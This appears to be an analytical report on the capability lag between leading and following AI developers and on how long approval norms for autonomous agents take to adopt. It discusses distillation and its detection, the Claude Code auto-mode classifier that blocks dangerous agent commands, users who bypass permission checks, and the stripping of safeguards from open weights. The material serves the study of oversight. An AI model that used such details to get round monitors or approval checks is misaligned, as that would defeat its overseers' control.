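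Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, especially about which approaches failed. It is hard to say how much this helps followers, because employers rarely publish what a new hire taught them. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that unpublished knowledge is very valuable. When METR examined the company's research in autumn 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

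### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many tasks and trains its own model on the answers. Using the stronger model to grade a weaker model's answers has some of the same effect, as scaling01 notes.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* gives the figures as 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for one account to look like a busy programmer's. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 32 billion, less than a thousandth of what the American hosting company Fireworks handles in a day.

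On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, alleged that six Chinese companies had bought American AI subscriptions in bulk since 2024 and trained on the outputs, extracting "capabilities worth billions". China's foreign ministry called the allegation "groundless" and credited the country's scientific self-reliance (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*).

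Neither accusation includes an estimate of how much capability the followers gained. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance, even though his employer would benefit if people believed it did. The analyst scaling01 looked for a jump in the speed of Chinese progress that might show when large-scale distillation began, and found that Chinese developers have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. He doesn't put much weight on this, because it could also come from training towards well-known tests, from picking out the two fastest Chinese companies, or from luck. Distillation has probably shortened the lag somewhat, but nobody outside these companies can say whether by weeks or months.

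A developer can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, limiting how much one customer may request, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. Anthropic has traced several distillation campaigns to Chinese companies, so detection works at least sometimes. But paying customers need full answers, and a distiller can buy the same answers through resellers or ordinary-looking accounts. Distillation can't begin until the follower has access to the stronger model, so keeping a model private for three months delays its distillation by three months, whether or not the developer can detect distillation.

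### More training on the same base model

Pretraining produces a base model. In post-training, the model then practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for success. Post-training can greatly improve a model without a new base model. For example, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, and said that both have the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training".

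Z.ai's results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw within two hours, show how much two months of this can achieve:

| Model | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 25% |

These figures are the developer's own and cover one field. An earlier pair of models shows a similar pattern on another test, CyberGym, where the agent has to trigger a known bug. GLM-5 solved 43.2%, and GLM-5.1, which also shares its predecessor's base, solved 68.7%.

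Leading developers have also found that a model's capability depends on more than its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. Kaplan compared this loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either but scored only 137. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 on its own, similar scale, so the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals about a year of progress.

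Followers therefore don't need a new base model each time the leaders release one. This also makes the lag less predictable, because a follower with an old base model can jump forward within two months. But post-training takes compute, difficult practice tasks and a reliable way to score the answers, and the leaders can spend more on all of these.

### Chips and export controls

The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Chinese developers rely partly on domestic alternatives such as Huawei's. The United States has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites.

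This has slowed Chinese developers less than the figure might suggest, partly because scarcity pushed them to be more efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that they found ways to run attention with about a tenth of the compute, while American developers had at first used more compute instead. Now that DeepSeek and others have published such methods, the leaders can use them too, on far more chips.

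Chips matter more for research than for any single training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour L and the compute available for experiments, K:

speed ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

With equal staff, a follower with a third of the leader's research compute would progress at 61% of the leader's speed, and one with a tenth would progress at 35%. The follower with a tenth would need 6.6 times the leader's research labour to keep pace. These estimates come from a model that uses assumed exponents and leaves out copying. Without copying, followers with so little compute should have fallen steadily further behind, but they haven't.

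### Money and the capacity to serve customers

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Few followers can keep up with that. But this spending covers serving customers as well as research, and some followers are rich. Amazon and Meta both publish weights, DeepSeek has raised billions, and The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry that have started building their own models. Lack of money will probably force out some smaller followers without stopping the best one, which determines the lag.

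A follower also needs chips to run its model for customers. Newer chips let a developer run more copies of its model, and run them faster, and scaling01 argues that followers look closer than they are because benchmarks don't measure this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's tests. He estimates that Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion, so Moonshot may have needed a bigger and more expensive model to get those results.

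Publishing the weights removes much of this limit, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips, and American hosts can buy chips that Moonshot can't. One such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Export controls therefore limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve itself much more than they limit how many people use its models.

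### Models the leaders keep to themselves

A leader that delays a release denies followers a model to distil and proof that its methods work. Safety testing already causes some delay. American developers test their models more thoroughly than Chinese developers do, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the true lag.

Competition among the leaders limits how long any of them can wait. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. If a developer held back a finished model for six months, several rivals could release better ones. The developer would also lose the income from the model while still paying for its chips.

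A leader can avoid some of that loss by using the unreleased model in its own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including the latest internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's current pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its old one. Someone who looks only at public models could still argue that little has changed. If leaders increasingly keep their best work internal, public measurements will show a stable lag while the real lag grows.

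### Why followers publish weights, and when they might stop

Publishing weights gives away an expensive product, so companies need a commercial reason to do it. Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's reasons in a 2024 essay, which Lambert considers one of the clearest explanations (*Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, 2026). Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models, and free models keep it from depending on a competitor's. Amazon profits when customers run any model on its cloud. For smaller companies like Moonshot and Z.ai, published weights bring in users who might otherwise never try a Chinese service and might not be allowed to send it their data.

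Followers' models appeal to businesses partly because they are cheap. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that models such as GLM-5.2 handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models. Cheap models of that quality could turn AI into a commodity, which Cloutier and colleagues say would be disastrous for the leaders' profit margins. A follower with little market share has less to lose from low prices and may even welcome them.

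This changes once a follower has a model good enough to sell at a high price, because every company that hosts the weights then competes with the follower's own service. Moonshot already requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which shows that it wants a share of their income. Both Moonshot and Z.ai now launch new models as a service first and plan to publish the weights some weeks later. If followers lengthened that delay or stopped publishing, the lag for downloadable models would grow even if the followers' research did not slow down. But one company that keeps publishing without a long delay is enough to prevent this. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the leaders when it came out, so if every Chinese company had stopped publishing, the best downloadable model would have been around six months behind instead of three.

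### The forecast that the lag shrinks to nothing

People who expect followers to catch up completely rely mostly on trend lines. If the trends that scaling01 fitted to the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 continue, Moonshot will overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027. The trend also has a plausible explanation, since reproducing an advance is easier than making it first, and every mechanism described above, from cheaper training to distillation, helps followers.

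On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same analyst's trend lines never cross:

| Developer | Gain in ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, including Mythos Preview | 25 |
| Anthropic, without Mythos Preview | 18.1 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 |

On this index, Z.ai was gaining on OpenAI but not on Anthropic, so whether followers are catching up depends on which leader they are compared with. The trends for individual companies have also been unreliable. In July, scaling01 found that Google was already behind the Chinese developers and had a poor trend. Four months later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third in the world, ahead of all the Chinese developers.

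Copying can explain why a lag stays small, but copying alone can't reduce it to zero. As a follower gets closer to the leaders, it can learn less from their work about what to try next and has to pay for more experiments of its own. To catch up completely, it needs its own research to be nearly as productive as the leaders'.

### The forecast that the leaders pull away

The opposite forecast is that the gap will widen once AI systems do AI research. A leader's best model helps its staff build the next one sooner, and that model helps even more. Followers have weaker models and fewer chips, so they speed up less.

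The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace rose 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

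*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

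These results have several weaknesses as evidence for a growing lead. The estimated increase ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The tasks have clear answers, so the finding may not apply to research that requires judgement. Because Anthropic redacted so much, outsiders can't check the evidence METR relied on most.

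Estimates of how much AI speeds up research also vary widely. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because programming is only part of research, which is only part of progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from Anthropic's eightfold increase in daily code that its coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, but some of his colleagues disagree. Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain said in September, before METR published its assessment, that the developers' published data were not strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration (Lambert, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, 2026).

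Tadepalli disputes AI's share of the speed-up. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and he calculates that this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. Under his formula, doubling research labour alone multiplies the speed by 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. His objection supports the case that the leaders will pull away, because if the acceleration takes both good models and a great many chips, a follower can't reproduce it just by downloading a good model.

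Followers get some of the same benefit. Kimi K3 matched the frontier model Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Skill at writing this code makes experiments cheaper. Followers can also use the leaders' public models in their research.

Leaders appear to have pulled away only slightly since October 2025, when Anthropic's acceleration began. Epoch's measure of the average lag rose from three months to four, and the British AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber capabilities broadly unchanged between July and December 2026. Either the followers sped up too, or they copied the leaders fast enough to offset the acceleration, or the leaders' extra progress is still in models they haven't released.

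### What each forecast predicts for 2027

The forecasts differ most clearly in how long followers will take to match a particular model. In the table, followers are 8 ECI points behind the leaders at the start of 2027, which is Epoch's average gap for early 2026, and the old pace for both sides is 14 points a year. The last column shows how long a follower would take to match a model that the leaders have on 1 July 2027.

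| Assumption for 2027 | Leaders' gain | Followers' gain | Gap at the end of 2027 | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 14 | 14 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Followers draw level by the end of the year | 14 | 22 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Both sides double their pace | 28 | 28 | 8 | 3.4 |
| Leaders double, followers gain half as much speed | 28 | 21 | 15 | 6.6 |
| Leaders speed up 1.4-fold, followers don't | 19.6 | 14 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
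| Leaders double, followers don't | 28 | 14 | 22 | 12.9 |

To eliminate the lag during 2027, followers would have to gain 22 points, well above the 16.2 of Z.ai's trend. If they did, open-weight models would match the leaders' summer releases by early September. In the strongest version of the opposite forecast, they wouldn't match them until late July 2028. In a still more extreme extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz cites, Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027, and AI could be doing nearly all of it by the end of the year. In that case, the table would understate how fast the leaders move.

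A wider capability gap doesn't always give the leaders more time. When the leaders double their pace and the followers speed up half as much, the gap nearly doubles, but the time followers need to catch up hardly changes because they gain each point faster. If both sides double their pace, the gap in points stays the same but that time halves, and the leaders would have about three and a half months to agree on a norm for each new capability.

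The table assumes that followers' speed doesn't depend on the leaders. If their progress depends mainly on how quickly the leaders' methods leak, the wait for them to catch up equals how long those methods stay secret, and even a tenfold acceleration by the leaders would not lengthen it. A lead of a year or more therefore requires the leaders both to speed up and to keep their methods and best models private. For 2027, the middle rows seem more likely than either extreme, with a wait of roughly three to nine months. Results on private benchmarks should narrow that range by the autumn if the leaders release the models they have.

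## From published weights to a working autonomous agent

A follower's published weights are large files that can't do any work by themselves. An online shop that wants an agent to fix its checkout page unsupervised also needs a harness, permission settings, connections to its own code and computers to run the model. It then has to test the agent and decide who will maintain it and who will pay for its mistakes. A hobbyist can do all this in days, while an ordinary company may need four months to a year. This work lengthens the leaders' window only if buyers start it after the weights come out, and many have already done most of it with another model.

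### Hardware and hosting

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, and the model needs more memory while it runs. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

Most users avoid this problem by renting access to a hosted model. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) describes traffic through the company's gateway, which passes customers' requests to many developers' models. Customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Two weeks after its launch in July, K3 ranked eighth on the gateway by volume. Its weights had been public for only a few days by then, so nearly all early users must have relied on Moonshot's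 own service.

People who run a model at home have to use a smaller one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier "within a year or less". According to a copy of its text on the Longterm Wiki, a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. It had published no newer estimate by late November 2026. The comparison covered models of up to about 40 billion parameters, and K3 is 70 times that size. Someone who uses only their own computer may therefore be a year or more behind the leaders. Renting computing power removes the size limit, so an individual can run the same model as a bank.

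### Running costs

In its cyber tests, AISI compared what open and closed models cost to run:

| Work | Leader's model | Follower's model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.6, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 |
| One long attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
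| A short task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed. The results on short tasks also make the cheaper model look better than it is, because they leave out any task it sometimes fails.

Part of the saving comes from waiting. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. GLM-5.2 was four months behind Opus 4.6 on short tasks, and at that rate the price would fall 1.7- to 2.2-fold in four months. GLM-5.2 was 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, only slightly more than the trend predicts. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 45 times cheaper than a model five months older, so DeepSeek must have had much lower costs or accepted much lower margins.

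DeepSeek has since raised its prices. According to Mozilla, the price of output rose 2.3- to 4.6-fold on 16 August. Even if the whole cost of a V4 Pro task had risen 4.6-fold, it would be about $1.29, roughly a tenth of the cost with Opus 4.5.

A buyer saves about $9 per task with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten minutes of review by an engineer at $60 an hour costs $10, so for work like this the lower price could draw a buyer to a follower as strongly as the lack of an approval step.

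### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best-documented case of an autonomous agent spreading outside the large developers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released it as a weekend project in November 2025. According to O'Reilly, users messaged it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it managed their calendars, sorted their email, ran scripts or browsed the web.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent software, examined the design of OpenClaw. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer with all the permissions of the user's account. It asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as running a command or deleting a file, but the user can choose "allow always" for a whole type of action. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that found most users did so. By default, the agent could also take any number of steps before stopping.

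Steinberger's first version, Clawdbot, used Anthropic's Claude. He changed the name after Anthropic raised trademark concerns. On 29 January 2026 he relaunched it as OpenClaw, with support for models from OpenAI and Google and for models running on the user's own machine. Li and colleagues report that people have since used it with more than 350 models. After the relaunch, no single developer could have made OpenClaw's users keep an approval step, because users could switch to another developer's model.

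OpenClaw spread extremely fast. Users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, give stars to projects they like. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenClaw had over 114,000 stars at two months old, even though it was awkward to set up. By 3 March it had 250,829, more than any other software project on the site. Stars take little effort to give, so estimates of use matter more. Li and colleagues put these at over three million monthly users and 500,000 running copies in April.

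Other programmers copied the idea almost immediately. Four popular rewrites appeared between 31 January and 13 February, one with only about 700 lines of code. By March the Chinese technology company Tencent had a version for businesses, and two followers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had Kimi Claw and MaxClaw, versions built around their own models. A follower with a good model therefore needed at most two months to offer it in a harness of this kind.

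OpenAI hired Steinberger on 15 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Altman also expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. In a post reproduced in the blog entry *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger wrote that his next aim was to build an agent that "even my mum can use", and that this would need access to the newest models and much more thought about safety.

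Few large companies adopted OpenClaw, and Li and colleagues found no customers for it in the Fortune 500. LangGraph, a tool for building agents, had less than a tenth as many stars but ran in production at 400 companies. OpenClaw lacked features that large companies require, including records of what the agent did, control over which employees may use it, and a support contract.

Governments had done little by April. Li and colleagues write that OpenClaw had begun to attract official attention, but that nobody had publicly confirmed a formal review across several countries. They also write that the European Union's AI Act doesn't specifically address agents with this much access to a computer.

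Users liked OpenClaw's work more than they liked supervising it. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had tried OpenClaw, recording what mattered to each writer, such as affordability or control, and whether the writer got it. Writers got what they wanted in 68% of posts about how well the agent did its tasks, but in only 35% of posts about the money or effort it took and 11% of posts about risk. People with a complaint may be more likely to post, so the differences between topics are more informative than the percentages. Those differences suggest that many people kept using agents they found hard to oversee.

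### Integration, testing and support

An agent working for a shop needs access to the shop's code, order database and perhaps email. OpenClaw's users can install add-ons for many of these connections. *After the Party* (2026) found that the number of add-ons nearly doubled between March and July, and that tens of thousands showed signs of running commands or using the network. Security scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the problem cases in a checked sample. A hobbyist can install an add-on in a minute, but a careful company would therefore have to inspect each one or write its own.

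Testing takes time because rare failures are hard to rule out. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 jobs in a row, so a company that sees 299 successes and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If the agent fails even once, the company needs a longer trial to reach the same confidence. An agent that answers 200 emails a day can finish 299 jobs in two days, but one that makes ten changes a day to the shop's code needs a month.

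Leading developers also supply much of the compliance paperwork. Mozilla notes that closed models come with standard security audits, arrangements for American health-privacy law and promises not to keep customers' data. A firm running downloaded weights has to arrange most of this itself or buy it from a host. DeepSeek's MIT licence comes with no warranty, so a firm using its weights can't expect DeepSeek to repair the model or pay for damage.

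These difficulties show up in a survey that Mozilla ran with the research company SlashData in May 2026. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 51% of developers who used open models had them in production (a product that real users relied on), compared with 63% for closed models. When Mozilla asked about obstacles to using open models, 27% named computing costs, 26% security or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough, and 12% had no major difficulty.

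Larger companies put closed models into production more often than small ones did, 73% compared with 54%. For open models, the rate stayed between 53% and 57% at every company size. SlashData concludes that money and expertise can't be the main barrier to deploying open models, since large companies have more of both. But large companies also have stricter rules on suppliers and data, which could cancel out that advantage. The survey took place before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out. Because it measured use at a single point in time, the 12-point gap can't be converted into a delay in months.

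### How long each step takes

Nobody has published timings for these steps, so the table gives rough estimates in days, guided by OpenClaw's history and the testing arithmetic. The skilled firm already builds software with AI models. The ordinary firm has a small technical staff and needs approval from its lawyers and security team. The individual rents a model and uses a harness like OpenClaw.

| Step | Skilled firm | Ordinary firm | Individual |
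|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 1–7 | 7–60 | 0–1 |
| Harness | 1–14 | 7–30 | 0–2 |
| Permissions | 1–2 | 7–30 | 0 |
| Integration | 3–14 | 30–90 | 1–7 |
| Reliability tests | 7–30 | 30–60 | 0–7 |
| Support and liability | 7–14 | 30–90 | 0 |
| **Total, one step at a time** | **20–81** | **111–360** | **1–17** |
| **New model in an existing agent** | **7–31** | **30–61** | **0–8** |

The totals are upper limits in one respect, because a firm's lawyers can work on the contract while its engineers build the connections. The individual's total is short because most individuals skip the steps that protect other people; for example, setting permissions takes no time if the user allows everything.

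According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, someone who runs the weights can also remove the model's own safeguards, so the developer can't count on those safeguards to replace the missing approvals.

The last row of the table matters most for future norms. A firm that already runs an agent on Claude has its harness, connections and legal approvals in place. When a follower's model becomes good enough, the firm only has to switch models, which takes a day at most, and repeat the tests. It may also need a new contract if the model comes from a different host, but renting through a gateway can avoid that.

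Vercel's data suggest that many firms switch this quickly. Among the thousands of teams that used its gateway heavily in both June and July 2026, three in five moved at least a quarter of their work to different models. Models that had not been available on the gateway six months earlier processed 81% of its text in July. These teams chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably closer to the skilled firm in the table than to the ordinary one.

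### Open models' share of the traffic

Open models' share of the volume on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that the share reached a record 62% on 22 August and averaged about half over the preceding two months. On OpenRouter, a similar service, Mozilla found that DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests on 3 August, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place.

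Volume overstates how far customers have moved to followers' models, because they send followers a lot of cheap work. In July, open models handled 36% of the volume on Vercel's gateway but received 8.6% of the spending. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the text, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Vercel concludes that buyers first decide how good a model the job needs, then look for the best price. Still, open models' share of spending more than doubled in July, and almost all of the increase went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models could do long agent tasks.

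These figures exclude customers who buy directly from the leading developers. Only about one in eight of Vercel's business customers was running an open model in production in June.

The expensive work has moved more slowly partly because the leaders' products are better finished. Cloutier and colleagues attribute their preference for Claude Fable 5 over Kimi K3 partly to Claude Code. To match the leaders' products, a follower has to match this kind of software as well as the model.

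### What the leaders' own agents do without approval

In early 2026, Claude Code followed something close to a strict approval norm. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published in March, describes a default in which "every file write and bash command asks for approval". Bash is a program for typing commands to a computer. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second AI system called a classifier checks each action. It allows actions that look safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time.

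In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on these plans. In August, large companies had to switch it on themselves, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review and another called Full Access.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of the prompts. In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' success rate fell from about 17% at the start of a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

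Only six of the commands that the testers stopped had got past the classifier, so putting a person behind it would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a striking result against having a person approve every command, but Anthropic sells the product and designed the test. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. An engineer about to change a live shop would probably pay more attention.

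Anthropic's other figures show that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. This suggests that people exercise judgement when they get one meaningful question instead of hundreds of small ones. A norm that requires approval of plans, and of the final step before a change goes live, could preserve more real control than one that requires approval of every command. Some companies already work this way. Adobe runs its agents in auto mode to build web pages, and its engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

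### How often people let agents act alone

Many users had stopped approving each action long before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

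Experienced users also delegate more. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* summarizes Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic describes this as accumulating trust, though people who like to delegate may also be the ones who keep using the product. The study also found that the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

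The amount of work involved is large. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. Sacra's *$340M/year Heroku for Claude Code* reports that by June 2026 agents started more than half of all deployments on Vercel, another web host, up from less than 3% in late 2025. A deployment puts a new version of a site online, which is the step the shop's engineer was supposed to approve. Some of these versions are previews that customers never see, and a person may have approved many of the others first, so the figure doesn't show how many changes went live unreviewed.

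### Whether followers are needed to break the norm

If the norm is that a person must approve every command, one of the three leaders has already dropped it as its default, and many of its customers had stopped following it before then. The reasons had little to do with Chinese rivals. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic that human review becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run at the same time. Business customers who used auto mode also completed about 25% more code changes, although more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it.

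The change may even make the leaders harder to undercut. In the earlier break-point example, an automatic check that costs almost nothing and catches 89% of failures would make the leader's agent a better buy than the follower's unsupervised one, no matter how much damage a failure causes. A follower could add a similar check, but it would then be competing on the quality of its safeguards.

Followers still matter for the limits that the leaders keep. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site. A user who wants the agent to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and a company's administrators can add further prohibitions. If the three leaders agreed to require a human decision before any payment or change to a live system, they could add this to their products with one update.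 A customer who objected would then need another developer's model, and would probably have an agent running on it within a month or two of finding one good enough.

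## How long it takes to agree and enforce a norm

A leading developer can add an approval step to its products with one software update. Deciding what the step should cover, getting rivals to accept the same rule and checking that they follow it take up most of the time. This work has four stages: a company's own rule, an agreement among the leaders, a binding law, and enforcement. A norm can skip some stages, since the leaders can agree without a law and a legislature can act before the leaders agree.

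The table shows how long each stage took in real cases. For a company's own rule, the time runs from the public proposal to the company's announcement that it has acted on the proposal. For the White House accord, it runs from signature to the compliance date, which leaves out any private talks beforehand and makes the accord look faster than it was. For the American laws, it runs from the first bill to the day they take effect. The European duty has two rows because one starting point gives nearly twice the time of the other.

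| Stage | Case | Start | End | Months | Autonomy norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rule | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Mid-September 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 1 | No, outside checks |
| Own rule | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Mid-September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2.5 | In part |
| Agreement | White House accord, auditors | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 3 | No, auditing |
| Agreement | White House accord, internal controls | 29 September 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 4 | None so far |
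| Agreement | Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | No deadline | – | No, testing and alerts |
| Agreement | Common limits on the pace of AI | Mid-September 2026 | None by early December 2026 | Over 2.5 | In part |
| Agreement | United Nations talks on autonomous weapons | November 2017 | None by November 2026 | Over 108 | Yes |
| Law | California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 | No, disclosure |
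| Law | New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 | No, disclosure |
| Law | EU AI Act's oversight duty, from the Act's entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 40 | Yes |
| Law | The same duty, from the first proposal | April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 79 | Yes |
| Enforcement | First large fine under EU privacy law | 25 May 2018 | 21 January 2019 | 8 | No, privacy |

Only the AI Act and the weapons talks contain a full autonomy norm, and they are the slowest cases, partly because treaties and European laws are slow whatever they contain. Two California bills allow a fairer comparison. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its provision closest to an autonomy norm would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement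 and relied on disclosure. It took effect within a year of its introduction, 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

### Rules a company sets for itself

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. By 15 October six METR staff members had it, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They can report on how the company tests and oversees its models, but agents don't have to wait for the evaluators before acting.

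Anthropic's second rule is closer to the research norm. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the company announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and can do no useful research during the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it to 150 to 180 days and slows progress by 40% to 50%. These slowdowns are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the older model. A wait gives people time to test the new model but doesn't require anyone to approve what it does afterwards, so it only partly meets the research norm.

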